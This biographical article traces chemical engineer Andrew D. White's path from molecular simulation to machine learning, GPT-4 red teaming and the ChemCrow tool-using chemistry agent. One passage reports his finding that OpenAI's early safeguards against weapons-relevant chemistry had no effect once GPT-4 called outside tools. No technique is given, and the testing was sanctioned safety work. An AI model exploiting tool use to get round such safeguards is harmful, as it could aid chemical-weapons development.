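# Andrew D. White: from computational chemistry to cofounding FutureHouse

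## Education and training in molecular simulation

Andrew D. White is an American chemical engineer who builds AI systems for scientific research. He graduated from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana in 2008, earned his PhD at the University of Washington in 2013, and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Chicago. He joined the chemical engineering faculty of the University of Rochester in January 2015, according to The Org's online profile *Andrew White*. A 2019 stay at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles led him into deep learning, and in August 2022 he began testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, months before its release. ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, followed in March 2023. That year he also cofounded FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, with the physicist and bioengineer Sam Rodriques. He is now chief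 technology officer of Edison Scientific, which FutureHouse spun out as a company in 2025.

White trained in statistical mechanics, which uses the probabilities of possible atomic arrangements to work out how a gas, a liquid or a protein behaves. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, he described it as the statistics of systems with an enormous number of degrees of freedom. Much of the work uses molecular dynamics, a computer simulation that moves atoms in tiny time steps according to the forces between them. Those forces come from a force field, an approximate formula for the system's energy. One set of White's doctoral runs simulated a chain of at most twelve amino acids in a box of water for 20 nanoseconds. Each step covered 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second),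 so a run took ten million steps. Such a simulation can give misleading results if the formula is inaccurate or the run is too short to reach the arrangements that matter. In January 2026, on Latent Space's *Automating Science*, White called molecular dynamics overrated.

His current work is based on language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write code. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools and using the results.

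### Rose-Hulman and Magdeburg

White received a Bachelor of Science in chemical engineering in 2008, magna cum laude, with a minor in German language and culture, according to the vita at the end of his dissertation, White (2013), *Modeling Nonspecific Interactions at Biological Interfaces*. An alumni profile from Rose-Hulman (2024) also gives 2008. The Rochester Engineering Society's *2021 Kate Gleason Young Engineer of the Year Andrew D. White, PhD* (2022) gives 2007, which is probably a mistake.

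Alongside his German minor, White spent a year at Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg, where he took all his third-year core chemical engineering classes in German. He told the Rochester Engineering Society that the year taught him what it was like to struggle with a language and a culture. The Org also lists early research at a Max Planck Institute. In his dissertation's dedication, White credits a summer of Saturday trips to learn programming with leading him to simulation.

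### Surfaces that proteins do not stick to

Shaoyi Jiang supervised the PhD in Seattle. Jiang chaired the supervisory committee and is a coauthor of all eleven papers in White's 2013 vita.

The subject was how molecules stick to each other. Chemists mostly study specific interactions, in which a molecule binds one target strongly, as an antibody does. Nonspecific interactions are weak and happen with nearly everything, and they add up in blood because it contains many kinds of protein. White noted that antibodies for cancer markers already existed in 2013, yet most sensors failed to detect those markers in whole blood because so much else stuck to the sensors, a build-up engineers call fouling.

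Nobody can simulate a coating against every protein it might meet, so White simulated water instead. If a surface holds water tightly, a protein needs energy to push that water aside. Earlier experiments by Ostuni and colleagues had suggested that a good coating should attract water, carry no net charge, and contain groups that accept hydrogen bonds but none that donate them. A peptide (a short chain of amino acids) can't easily meet all these criteria. Mixing positive and negative amino acids lets it attract water and carry no net charge, but the positive ones, lysine and arginine, both donate hydrogen bonds.

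White compared pairs of amino acids by the strength of their salt bridges, the links between positively and negatively charged side chains. Side chains that bind each other or nearby proteins bind water less strongly. He computed the free energy of each pairing and found that arginine bound glutamic acid most strongly and aspartic acid least, while lysine bound the two acids about equally. Nuclear magnetic resonance measurements confirmed this difference between arginine and lysine. White chose lysine with glutamic acid, although arginine with aspartic acid was the best pair by free energy alone, because arginine would also bind the abundant glutamic acid on the surfaces of proteins.

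The rest of the molecule had to hold the coating in place. Cysteine, which contains sulphur, bonded the chain to a gold chip, and four prolines in a row kept it stiff and straight so that neighbouring chains would pack closely. In simulation, the prolines stretched the chain further than four glycines did. On the chips, fibrinogen, a clotting protein, stuck at 4.4 ± 2.9 nanograms per square centimetre with the proline linker and 17.9 ± 11.4 with the glycine linker. The proline figure is below 5, the "ultra-low fouling" standard that White took as the level at which blood will not clot on a material. But the two ranges overlap, so proline's advantage over glycine is less certain than the averages suggest.

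White's other approach used no simulation. In *Decoding nonspecific interactions from nature* (2012), White, Nowinski, Huang and colleagues studied proteins that already avoid sticking. Some work in the cytoplasm, the crowded interior of the cell. Others are molecular chaperones, large complexes that enclose misfolded proteins while they refold and then release them. The team took crystal structures of 1,162 human proteins, 221 of them from the cytoplasm and 34 from the space outside cells, and mapped the inner walls of five chaperones. They counted an amino acid as "surface" if at least 30% of its maximum area was exposed.

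Lysine and glutamic acid were the most common surface amino acids, and their combined share rose with the harshness of the setting, from 21% on proteins outside cells to 27.5% in the cytoplasm, 38% inside chaperones and 52% inside chaperones from a heat-loving microbe. Proteins need water-loving amino acids on the outside to keep their shape, but White argued that this cannot fully explain the abundance, because lysine and glutamic acid are not the most water-loving of the twenty. In the structures, both also rarely touch other amino acids and keep more water around them than most.

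The order of these amino acids along the chain looked close to random. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Protein surface study to design new stealth compounds* (2012), a summary for general readers, misleadingly credited "sequence design", but the pattern was in the composition. The team therefore made a peptide with lysine or glutamic acid placed at random in seven positions, attached it to gold and ran protein solution over it for ten minutes. After a rinse, the remaining fibrinogen was comparable to the 5-nanogram standard.

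A peptide of seven asparagines, the best-performing uncharged amino acid in the survey, also fell below the threshold, so the experiment supports the survey's ranking more than it supports a special role for charge. The comparison surfaces were bare gold and a glycine peptide. A peptide made from a low-ranked amino acid, such as arginine, would have been a harder test.

Two other parts of the dissertation foreshadow White's later work. The first is a simple model of whether chaperones actively help proteins to fold or merely shelter them. Across 528 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, the model predicted that the chaperone's closed chamber stabilises the folded state, as expected, but it also predicted a weak stabilising effect from the open chamber, which does not fit the accepted mechanism. In the second, White fitted statistical models to screening experiments on large peptide libraries,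 so he was already learning patterns from data six years before his stay in Los Angeles.

In 2022 he still named the peptide coating as his greatest engineering achievement. He told the Rochester Engineering Society that it had been used in biological implants, in drug design and to detect cancer biomarkers.

### Experiment directed simulation

White then moved to Chicago as a Yen Postdoctoral Fellow, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers profile *Andrew White*. The University of Toronto's *Andrew White* lists the fellowship at the Institute for Biophysical Dynamics. The Org also lists him as an assistant professor at Chicago, which conflicts with the other biographies. He worked with the theoretical chemist Gregory Voth on the accuracy of force fields. *Efficient and Minimal Method to Bias Molecular Simulations with Experimental Data* (White and Voth, 2014) introduced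 experiment directed simulation (EDS).

EDS addresses cases where a simulation's average for some quantity, such as the number of neighbours around an ion, differs from the laboratory measurement. The traditional approach is to adjust the force field and rerun the simulation until the two agree. But a force field has many adjustable terms, and many different adjustments would produce the right average. EDS uses the one that changes the original simulation least.

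"Least" has an exact meaning. Let x be an arrangement of the atoms, p(x) its probability in the original simulation, and f(x) the quantity that someone has measured. EDS needs a new distribution p′(x) under which the average of f equals the measured value. Of all the candidates, it takes the one with the smallest relative entropy,

D = ∫ p′(x) ln[p′(x) / p(x)] dx,

which expresses in units called nats how far p′ has moved from p. Minimising D while holding the average of f at its target, with λ as the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, gives

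p′(x) = p(x) exp(−λf(x)) / Z,

where Z rescales the total probability to one. Chemists call this the maximum-entropy solution. In a simulation at fixed temperature T, p(x) is proportional to exp(−U(x)/kT), where U is the potential energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying by exp(−λf) is therefore the same as adding a term kTλf(x) to the energy. Amirkulova and White (2019), in *Recent advances in maximum entropy biasing techniques for molecular dynamics*, absorb the kT into λ and write the corrected energy as U + λf.

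That settles the form of the correction and leaves its size open. The right λ depends on averages that only a simulation can supply, so EDS searches for it during the run:

1. The simulation runs for a short stretch, at first with no correction, and the program averages f.
2. If the average is too high, λ goes up, which makes high values of f cost more energy. If it is too low, λ goes down.
3. The size of the change depends on the gap between average and target, multiplied by the variance of f, because the variance determines how strongly the average responds to λ. The steps shrink as the run goes on.
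4. Once λ has settled, the user fixes it and runs an ordinary simulation with the corrected energy.

Raising λ always lowers the average of f, so at most one value of λ can match the target. The user still has to choose the size of the first step and the length of each stretch. The updates also add energy to the system, and the thermostat (the part of the program that holds the temperature steady) has to remove it fast enough.

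For example, suppose that x is a single number, that the simulation gives it a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the measured mean is 0.5. Here f(x) = x. Multiplying exp(−x²/2) by exp(−λx) and completing the square gives another normal distribution, with mean −λ and variance 1. Matching the measured mean therefore requires λ = −0.5. The variance stays at 1, and the relative entropy is λ²/2, or 0.125 nats. With a first step of 0.2 and perfect averages, the search would take λ from 0 to −0.2, then −0.30, then −0.37, approaching −0.5.

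A more obvious fix is a spring that pulls x towards some point. In the same example, with energies in units of kT, a spring of stiffness 1 centred on x = 1 also produces a mean of 0.5. But it reduces the variance, which was never in dispute, to 0.5, and the relative entropy from the original distribution is about 0.22 nats. Hocky and White (2022) set a very similar exercise in their EDS tutorial, *PLUMED Masterclass 22.6*.

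Methods for making minimal corrections already existed in 2014, but according to White and Voth, they needed replicas, which are copies of the system that run side by side. The user had to decide how many copies to run and how to set them up, and forces between copies could make the atoms move unphysically. EDS corrects a single simulation and yields one continuous trajectory, which matters for properties that depend on time, such as how long a hydrogen bond lasts. Amirkulova and White thought that a replica method and a method that reweights finished simulations both seemed to sample and scale better than EDS.

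EDS cannot account for shapes that a simulation never reaches. If a protein changes shape once in a millisecond and the run covers a microsecond, λ will settle on a value that does not reflect the second shape. EDS also matches experimental data only on average, so any single snapshot can be far off and the spread of values can still be wrong. White, Dama and Voth (2015), in *Designing Free Energy Surfaces That Match Experimental Data with Metadynamics*, extended the approach to whole distributions, though experiments seldom provide them.

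The measurement may also be wrong. The original method does not account for experimental error, and a user can only allow for it by stopping the search early, once the average falls within the error bars. Cesari and colleagues later fixed this by including a distribution of possible errors in the derivation.

Correcting one property with EDS also improves some uncorrected ones, but by how much is an open question. In White's later simulations of water, EDS adjusted only the number of oxygen neighbours around each oxygen atom, and the diffusion rate rose twelvefold, from about 0.005 to 0.06 square ångströms per picosecond. The experimental value is 0.23, so it is hard to accept the "near perfect agreement" on diffusivity that Amirkulova and White claim in their introduction.

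Despite the "experiment" in its name, EDS can also use targets from calculations. In *A Direct Method for Incorporating Experimental Data into Multiscale Coarse-Grained Models*, Dannenhoffer-Lafage, White and Voth (2016) corrected a simulation of ethylene carbonate, a solvent, using targets from more accurate quantum calculations. They then built coarser models from it, with one to three beads representing each molecule, and these models kept the improvement. Used this way, EDS transfers information from a more accurate simulation to one that needs less computation, and the result can be no more accurate than the quantum calculation.

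## Research at Rochester: from simulation to machine learning

White brought EDS and coarse-grained models to Rochester in January 2015 and used both mainly on peptides. He said on Latent Space that nobody cared about peptides when he was an assistant professor.

EDS does not determine which atoms should share a bead in a coarse-grained model. According to Grantome's *CHE 1764415*, the abstract of a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, the number of possible groupings grows rapidly with the size of the molecule, and many of them produce a model that behaves like a gas because its beads barely attract one another. Nobody had a rigorous theory for choosing among them. White's group worked on one, and in 2020 they published a way to predict the groupings with a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The publication list in the University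 of Rochester's *Andrew D. White* also includes a 2022 paper that used maximum entropy, the principle behind EDS, to infer where a disease outbreak began.

The exact date of his promotion to associate professor is unclear. He was still untenured in 2019, when he won Rochester's Curtis Award for teaching by nontenured faculty, and University of Rochester's *Develop Computationally Designed Zwitterionic Peptides* (2021) called him an associate professor on 19 July 2021. Much of his teaching helped students visualize molecules. The NSF grant included an augmented-reality laboratory where students could simplify a molecular model and see the result, and University of Rochester's *Congratulation Professor White* (2022) describes summer sessions where his group used virtual reality to teach thermodynamics to city school students.

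In 2018 White won the NSF's CAREER award, which provided $500,000 over five years to study how peptides assemble themselves. The University of Rochester's *2018 News Archive* (2018) credits the selection to his research proposal and a plan for outreach to local schools. In 2020 he received an Outstanding Investigator Award from the National Institutes of Health, which supports a laboratory's whole research programme instead of a single project. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' molecular simulation forum gave him its young investigator award the same year. The CAREER award was for simulation, but by 2022 Rochester was calling him a leader in "AI-driven materials design".

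### The turn of 2019

White told Latent Space that his early work was the inverse of machine learning, because he was fitting complicated models to very little data rather than simple models to a lot of data.

In 2019 White spent a sabbatical at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, part of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which was running a programme on machine learning and physics. Others there included Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks; Frank Noé, who applies machine learning to molecular simulation; and Matthias Rupp and Anatole von Lilienfeld. White told The Cognitive Revolution that Rupp and von Lilienfeld's system was already the state of the art for predicting the energies of small molecules. Most of the work still depended on features that researchers picked by hand. White said he did not really understand the field at that point. He then went to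 a materials science meeting in Tokyo, where he met the chemist Lee Cronin and the materials scientist Sergei Kalinin and found their strong opinions useful. In 2020 he and Kalinin published a paper on working out the forces between atoms from electron microscope data.

When he came back, he started teaching a class, CHE 478 (Machine Learning of Molecules and Materials), and writing a textbook, *Deep Learning for Molecules and Materials*. The machine-learning courses open to his PhD students ended with classifying images or processing sequences, methods that don't suit molecules well. Unlike the pixels in an image, the atoms in a molecule have no fixed order, and rotating the molecule doesn't change its energy. A good model therefore has to give the same answer however someone numbers the atoms or rotates the structure. The book began as something between course notes and a textbook, in a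 format that lets readers run the code on the page.

### Predicting chemical shifts

One of the first large results returned to EDS. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures the radio frequency at which an atomic nucleus responds in a strong magnetic field. The electrons around the nucleus shield it slightly, which changes that frequency. The size of the change, in parts per million (ppm), is the chemical shift. It depends on the atoms nearby, so it is a good experimental target for a simulation. To use it, the program must calculate the shift f from the positions of the atoms. It must also calculate the derivative, because a correction λf to the energy puts a force of −λ∇f on the atoms.

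In *Predicting chemical shifts with graph neural networks*, Yang, Chakraborty and White (2021) wanted a model that was accurate, differentiable and able to accept any molecule. Existing programs included SHIFTX+, which was accurate but not differentiable and used 97 features chosen by experts. CamShift was differentiable because it computes the shift from a polynomial in the distances between atoms, but it did not treat side chains and was insensitive to hydrogen bonds. Both programs worked only on proteins.

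Their network takes a fragment of up to 256 atoms. For each atom, the input gives the element and links to as many as 16 neighbours. Each link records the distance between the two atoms and whether they share a covalent bond or are merely close. The network represents each atom by 256 numbers, which at first depend only on the element. In each of four rounds, it computes a "message" from every neighbour, using the neighbour's numbers and the link, and adds the combined messages to the atom's own numbers. The final numbers reflect the atom's surroundings up to four links away, and three more layers convert them into a shift.

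The training data were measurements, which matters for White's later views. RefDB paired X-ray structures of 2,405 proteins with about 1.25 million measured shifts. The SHIFTX set had 197 training proteins, which its makers had checked more carefully, and 62 test proteins. The third set consisted of 369 small biological molecules. The quality of the data mattered more than the quantity, since leaving out RefDB raised the error on one important type of hydrogen only from 0.264 to 0.306 ppm.

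The table gives the root-mean-square error in ppm for two hydrogens in the protein backbone, one attached to nitrogen and the other (Hα) to the amino acid's central carbon.

| Method | H on nitrogen | Hα |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, trained on hydrogen only | 0.459 | 0.264 |
| Graph network, trained on all elements | 0.527 | 0.293 |
| SHIFTX+, default acidity and temperature | 0.455 | 0.248 |
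| SHIFTX+, as its developers report | 0.378 | 0.197 |
| CS2Backbone | 0.716 | 0.417 |
| UCBShiftX | 0.695 | 0.474 |
| Spread between repeat measurements | 0.176 | 0.138 |

Yang and colleagues describe the network as comparable to the state of the art, but this holds only under their restriction that models use the structure and no information about the experiment. When SHIFTX+ is given the real acidity and temperature, the network's Hα error is about a third larger than that of SHIFTX+. The version that also handles carbon, nitrogen and small molecules has no real competitor, but it is even less accurate.

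Speed is a clearer strength. The network takes 5.7 microseconds per shift on one graphics processor, or under six seconds for a million shifts. The team did not time the rival programs, so it is unknown how much faster the network is. Its speed advantage over quantum calculations is better supported. *GEqTrain* (2026), which presents a framework for training networks on three-dimensional structures, describes the standard quantum method for calculating chemical shifts in molecular solids as accurate but computationally demanding when there are many structures to screen.

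The most persuasive test used White's doctoral work. In 2013 he had found that the chemical shift of one hydrogen in arginine changes by 0.26 ppm when arginine's salt bridge to glutamic acid breaks. The network predicted a similar change, although salt bridges were not one of its input features. It also reproduced the known difference between helices and sheets, which most comparable programs receive as an input.

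### Explaining a prediction

A network with 1.2 million parameters outputs a number and no reason for it. It may even be right for a bad reason, as an image classifier is when it relies on a watermark. In *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022) proposed explaining a prediction with a second molecule, as close as possible to the first, for which the model gives a different answer. If ŷ(x) is the model's prediction for molecule x, the explanation is the x′ that

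minimises d(x, x′) subject to ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x).

The distance d is one minus the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of small substructures the two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If each molecule has 20 and they share 15, the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6.

Calculus is little help with this minimisation because molecules change by whole atoms, so the method, MMACE, uses trial and error. It writes the molecule in SELFIES, a text notation in which every string corresponds to a valid molecule, and makes 3,000 variants by inserting, deleting or replacing one or two symbols. It runs the model on each variant and discards those whose prediction stays the same. It then groups the remaining variants by similarity and takes the one closest to the original molecule from each group, so that the user sees a few different explanations. Since MMACE uses only the model's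 output, it works on any kind of model.

The choice of symbols affects how useful the suggestions are. When the team allowed every symbol in the training data, the best suggestion for making one molecule more soluble included a copper ion, which is unhelpful to a chemist. They recommend allowing only a short list of common elements. They also advise against making more than two changes, because after five, almost none of the resulting molecules resemble the original.

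In one of their examples, a model predicted that a molecule would not pass from the blood into the brain. Of the three closest variants that the model predicted would pass, two lacked the carboxylic acid group, and the third had an alcohol with a longer carbon chain in its place. The team summarized the result as "It would cross the blood–brain barrier if the carboxylic acid were removed."

Strictly, that sentence is about ŷ, the model's prediction, and not y, the molecule's actual behavior. Nobody made or tested the variants. If most of the acids in the training data had failed to reach the brain for some other reason, such as their size, a model could still have learned to reject acids, and MMACE would have produced the same explanation. Chemistry independently supports the explanation here, because carboxylic acids usually carry a charge in blood and charged molecules cross membranes poorly,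 but MMACE adds nothing to that evidence.

Wellawatte and colleagues themselves don't keep to this distinction when they conclude from their HIV model's counterfactuals that a diamide group contributes significantly to a molecule's activity. The counterfactuals show only that the group contributes to the model's output, and the model is mediocre. It scored 0.793 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while the best published models reached 0.945 to 0.993.

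The method works better as a check on the model. *A graph neural network approach for molecule carcinogenicity prediction* applied the team's software to a cancer-risk model and found that removing an iodine atom lowered the predicted risk, while adding a nitroso group raised it. Toxicologists already knew that both were warning signs. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, a 2025 comparison on three drug datasets, found that MMACE gave the most similar and most diverse counterfactuals, though a newer method proposed molecules that would be easier to make.

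### White's case against simulation

In the 2022 paper, White and his coauthors listed molecular dynamics and density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of a material's electrons, as "inherently interpretable". By January 2026 he was calling both overrated, DFT perhaps more so. He introduced the opinion on Latent Space as a way to boost the hosts' viewing figures, so some of the bluntness is for show, but he has a real argument for it.

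White argued that methods such as density functional theory (DFT) are less fundamental than they look. People who simulate water with DFT set the temperature to 330 kelvin, about 57°C, to get the behaviour of water at room temperature. They choose the approximation that reproduces the experiment, then describe the result as derived from first principles. White had done this himself. He spent about five months and roughly a million processor hours on military computers simulating how a proton hops through water, and said that all he learned was which settings reproduce some of water's properties. He also said that simulations "simulate really boring things really well". DFT is best suited to perfect crystals, he argued, while the catalysts that changed the world are messy, with impurities and boundaries between crystals.

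His main evidence is protein folding. D. E. Shaw Research, which White thinks had at least as much funding as DeepMind, designed its own chips with molecular dynamics algorithms built into the silicon. White had expected this approach to eventually fold perhaps one or two proteins a day on special machines. Then DeepMind released AlphaFold, a neural network that was trained on protein structures from X-ray crystallography and ran on a desktop computer. He calls this a head-to-head comparison between first principles and learning from experiments, which learning won by a very large margin.

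That is hard to dispute for predicting a protein's final shape. But AlphaFold could draw on decades of measured structures, and few problems in chemistry have comparable data. Molecular dynamics also shows how a protein moves, which a predicted structure does not. White was more even-handed in his earlier interview with The Cognitive Revolution, where he said that sometimes learned models seem to work, sometimes first principles do, and only laboratory measurement works every time.

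He has also put a price on the most ambitious simulation of all. On 26 September 2025, White (2025) estimated the computing needed to simulate a human cell for one day, atom by atom. A cell has about 10<sup>14</sup> atoms. A day is 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> femtoseconds, which rounds to 10<sup>20</sup> steps of one femtosecond each. Allowing 10<sup>4</sup> operations per atom per step gives

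10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> operations.

A supercomputer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need 10<sup>20</sup> seconds, or about three trillion years, to run the cell simulation. By the same arithmetic, a simulation like those White ran for his doctorate, with perhaps 10,000 atoms and ten million steps, takes only 10<sup>15</sup> operations. White expects the cell simulation to become possible in 2074, using 200 terawatts of power, roughly ten times what humanity uses now.

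Researchers can simulate a whole cell by leaving out the atoms. University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) describes a simulation of a bacterium's complete 105-minute life cycle that took six days of computer time. One graphics processor simulated the copying of the DNA and another did everything else. The stripped-down cell had about 500 genes and was far simpler than a human cell. Still, University of Illinois' *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports 50 such runs, and experimental collaborators supplied data to validate many aspects of the result. White's estimate doesn't count against this work, because it was for a level of detail that the Illinois team never attempted. His own group had also studied how to choose what to leave out, in its work on coarse-graining.

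White concedes that simulation is also useful for supplying training data where measurements are scarce. The networks in *GEqTrain*, for example, learn chemical shifts computed with DFT. White told Latent Space that molecular dynamics was "suddenly becoming interesting again" because everyone wants data generated from first principles. In February 2025 he had announced MDCrow, a set of language-model agents that set up and analyse molecular dynamics simulations.

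## Language models, GPT-4 testing and ChemCrow

White started using language models because of a practical problem in his old field, molecular dynamics. Researchers there often inspect their results in VMD, a program that draws molecules, and control it with scripts in a language called TCL. White told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody around him knew TCL, so every script meant searching the web, copying code and emailing friends. In May 2021, two years after his turn to machine learning, he and Glen Hocky, a chemist at New York University, built an interface that used a language model to turn spoken requests into scripts.

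In *Natural Language Processing Models That Automate Programming Will Transform Chemistry Research*, Hocky and White (2021) name the model as the ordinary GPT-3. White remembered it as Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to write code, but Codex came out that summer. After about a dozen examples, the model could draw a protein, select atoms and handle loose phrasing such as "wait, actually change that to be ribbons." The work took Hocky and White a few hours.

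Codex could write entire programs from a typed sentence. When Hocky and White asked it to compute how the energy of a hydrogen molecule changes as its two atoms separate, it wrote working code that also plotted the curve. It first chose a crude method, but switched to a far better one when they asked for the most accurate. Their later tests suggest that the switch came from word association rather than chemical judgement. A newer Codex model, asked for a "highly accurate" calculation, often chose a relativistic method regardless of the property being calculated, apparently because it had learned to associate "relativistic" with "accurate".

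The 2021 paper predicted that such models would let one research group do far more, and that teachers would have to rethink programming assignments. That August, a journal editor replied that the benefits for chemists were "not sufficiently clear". Hocky and White (2026), in *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years of language*, quote the reply and grade their predictions. They were right about teaching but wrong to expect that cost would hold the models back and that careful wording of requests would become a vital skill. Their forecast that Codex would make chemists better programmers was half right, since many people now paste in the output without much thought. They are a little generous in crediting themselves with an "implicit prediction" that models would use tools, and they admit that they didn't foresee agents. White was experimenting with an agent about sixteen months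 after the 2021 paper.

### Testing what the models knew

In *Assessment of chemistry knowledge in large language models that generate code*, White, Hocky and colleagues used 84 programming problems on ten topics to test whether these models know chemistry. A typical problem gave the model the opening of a function and a comment on what it should do, and left a gap to fill. A program then ran the code and checked the output. About 25 problems, such as drawing a complicated plot, needed human judges, so nine coauthors, all PhD students or postdocs, made 650 assessments.

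The best Codex model scored 72% on the automated tests, and a newer OpenAI model scored 75%. Two models from other developers scored 17% and 35%, though the team had refined the problems using the Codex model, which gave it an advantage. On the problems that needed judges, the Codex model scored 57%.

One of its mistakes shows why the judges mattered. The task was to simulate a particle on a spring by nudging it from its current position and accepting or rejecting each move according to the change in energy. In one answer, a faulty line instead drew each new position from between −1 and 1, so the particle could never go further out. Nobody would notice this with a stiff spring, because with a spring constant of 100 and a temperature of 1 (in the problem's units), the positions have a standard deviation of only √(1/100), or 0.1. At the same temperature, a spring constant of 1 gives a standard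 deviation of 1, and about 32% of the positions should lie outside the range from −1 to 1.

Changes to the text around a problem raised scores by about 30 percentage points. The abstract gives an unusual example, a copyright notice at the top of the file, which probably steered the model towards the polished code that usually carries such notices. But the notice did not improve the results of the best combination of model and settings. More ordinary context, such as loading the relevant chemistry library, had the largest effect.

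The worst result was in naming molecules. The team gave two models 100 small molecules in SMILES, the standard text notation for chemical structures, and neither could name any of them.

On Latent Space, White dated this benchmark to 2019 or 2020, which can't be right, because Codex didn't exist yet. The journal received the paper on 17 August 2022, the month he began testing GPT-4. The paper discloses that he became a paid consultant for OpenAI after submitting it.

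### Testing GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI wanted people who could judge whether its next model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. White told The Cognitive Revolution that very few people were working on language models in chemistry, and that OpenAI approached both him and Hocky. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), the group White joined consisted of 50 academics and experts who spent six months red teaming the model, or testing it for dangerous abilities or failures. White said that nobody knew what they were doing, and that he tried "random stuff".

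The model's answers alarmed White at first because they were coherent and the chemistry looked convincing. When he drew out the structures and traced each atom from one step to the next, he found that the chemistry was made up. The model had "no conception of how to move atoms between molecules". By October and early November he had concluded that "there's nothing to this" beyond a nice incremental improvement.

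He changed his mind again around the end of November, when he started connecting GPT-4 to outside tools. The model made much better progress when it had to use the tools instead of editing molecules itself. He also found that the safeguards OpenAI was then building "had no influence whatsoever" once the model was calling tools. The Financial Times reported in April 2023 that White had connected GPT-4 to sources such as scientific papers, which supports this part of his account. The account of how his views changed from month to month relies on his memory two years later.

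In 2024 White also tested o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. Standard benchmarks existed by then, so he spent his time on more exploratory ideas. The model came close to completing them but kept getting stuck on a single step. He thought that running it 32 times and taking the majority answer might get past this, but he didn't get to try it. He judged biology to be "very close" and chemistry "still not there", and he expected the next release to be able to plan syntheses and laboratory protocols.

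White thought the models learned chemistry backwards. They could discuss the rules of a reaction quite well but miscounted atoms and electrons, the mechanical part. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* describes a similar pattern in the ChemBench benchmark, where models outscored human chemists in every topic but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning.

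Models have improved a great deal since o1. Hocky and White gave o3, a later OpenAI model, a poor photograph of an exam, and it answered five short questions correctly in under a minute. In 2025 OpenAI put ChatGPT Agent in its "High capability" category for biological and chemical risk. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI did this as a precaution after 16 testers with relevant PhDs had probed the system, and that it had no definitive evidence the system could help make a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes new safeguards for increasingly capable models. Models remained weak at molecular structure for longer. Georgia Tech reported that GPT-5 scored 86.2% on recognition problems about molecules but only 43% when it had to generate them. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so those scores are out of date.

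### How ChemCrow works

ChemCrow grew out of the tool experiments. White built it with IBM Research and Philippe Schwaller's laboratory at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, in which GPT-4 selects the actions and specialist programs do most of the chemistry.

GPT-4 receives the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and what input it needs. It writes a "thought" about where the task stands, then names a tool and the input for it. Text generation pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text as an "observation". GPT-4 then writes another thought, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer. The pattern came from two earlier papers, ReAct and MRKL, which White credits with changing his view of what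 language models could do in chemistry.

The team counted 18 tools in ChemCrow. The general ones search the web, search papers with software that White wrote, run Python code, or ask the user a question. Others look up a molecule's structure, price or weight. One compares two molecules by Tanimoto similarity, the measure White's group had used in MMACE, and another proposes small changes to a molecule with a package from the same line of research. The reaction tools predict products, plan syntheses and send instructions to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory. One of the safety tools runs automatically when someone requests a synthesis and stops the program if the molecule is on a list of chemical weapons and their precursors.

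The simplest full example began with a request to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent:

1. GPT-4 used the search tools and chose DEET, a common repellent.
2. A lookup tool converted the name into SMILES, the form that the planning software accepts.
3. IBM's planning model proposed a route to DEET and translated it into a list of actions for the robot.
4. RoboRXN's software checked the list. Such lists often fail at first, for example because they specify too little solvent, so a language model revised the actions until they passed.
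5. The program asked the user for permission to start, and the robot made the DEET.

RoboRXN also made three known catalysts this way. Bran and colleagues call the syntheses autonomous, which is fair for the planning and corrections, but a person still had to approve the launch. White claimed more in an alumni profile for Rose-Hulman, describing a robot that would make an insecticide and then characterize it as one. DEET repels insects rather than killing them, and ChemCrow has no tool for testing what a product does.

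The team also reported a new molecule. A user asked ChemCrow to train a model on existing data and pick a chromophore (a light-absorbing molecule) with peak absorption at 369 nanometres. Its measured peak was 336 nanometres, a near miss, so calling it a "discovery" arguably overstates the result.

### Experts against a language-model judge

Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. Expert chemists scored the answers for correct chemistry, sound reasoning and completion of the task. The team also had GPT-4 grade the answers as a teacher would.

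The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks, but the GPT-4 judge rated GPT-4 higher. It gave high scores to fluent answers that looked complete, even when they were clearly wrong. White had reacted in much the same way in August 2022, until he drew the structures. The judge could not catch the errors because it and the model it was grading lacked the same knowledge. Bran and colleagues concluded that such a judge is unusable where factual accuracy matters.

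GPT-4 alone did better than ChemCrow on some easy tasks, including DEET, where it could reproduce a well-known synthesis from its training data. The paper's best-known demonstration therefore used a molecule for which the tools did not improve the written answer, though GPT-4 alone could not have operated the robot.

The experiment used only fourteen tasks, and the team acknowledges possible bias in how it chose them. The comparison model had no tools, not even a web search. The experiment is good evidence that tools help GPT-4, but it can't show whether a chemist using the same software would have needed GPT-4.

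### Whether ChemCrow was first

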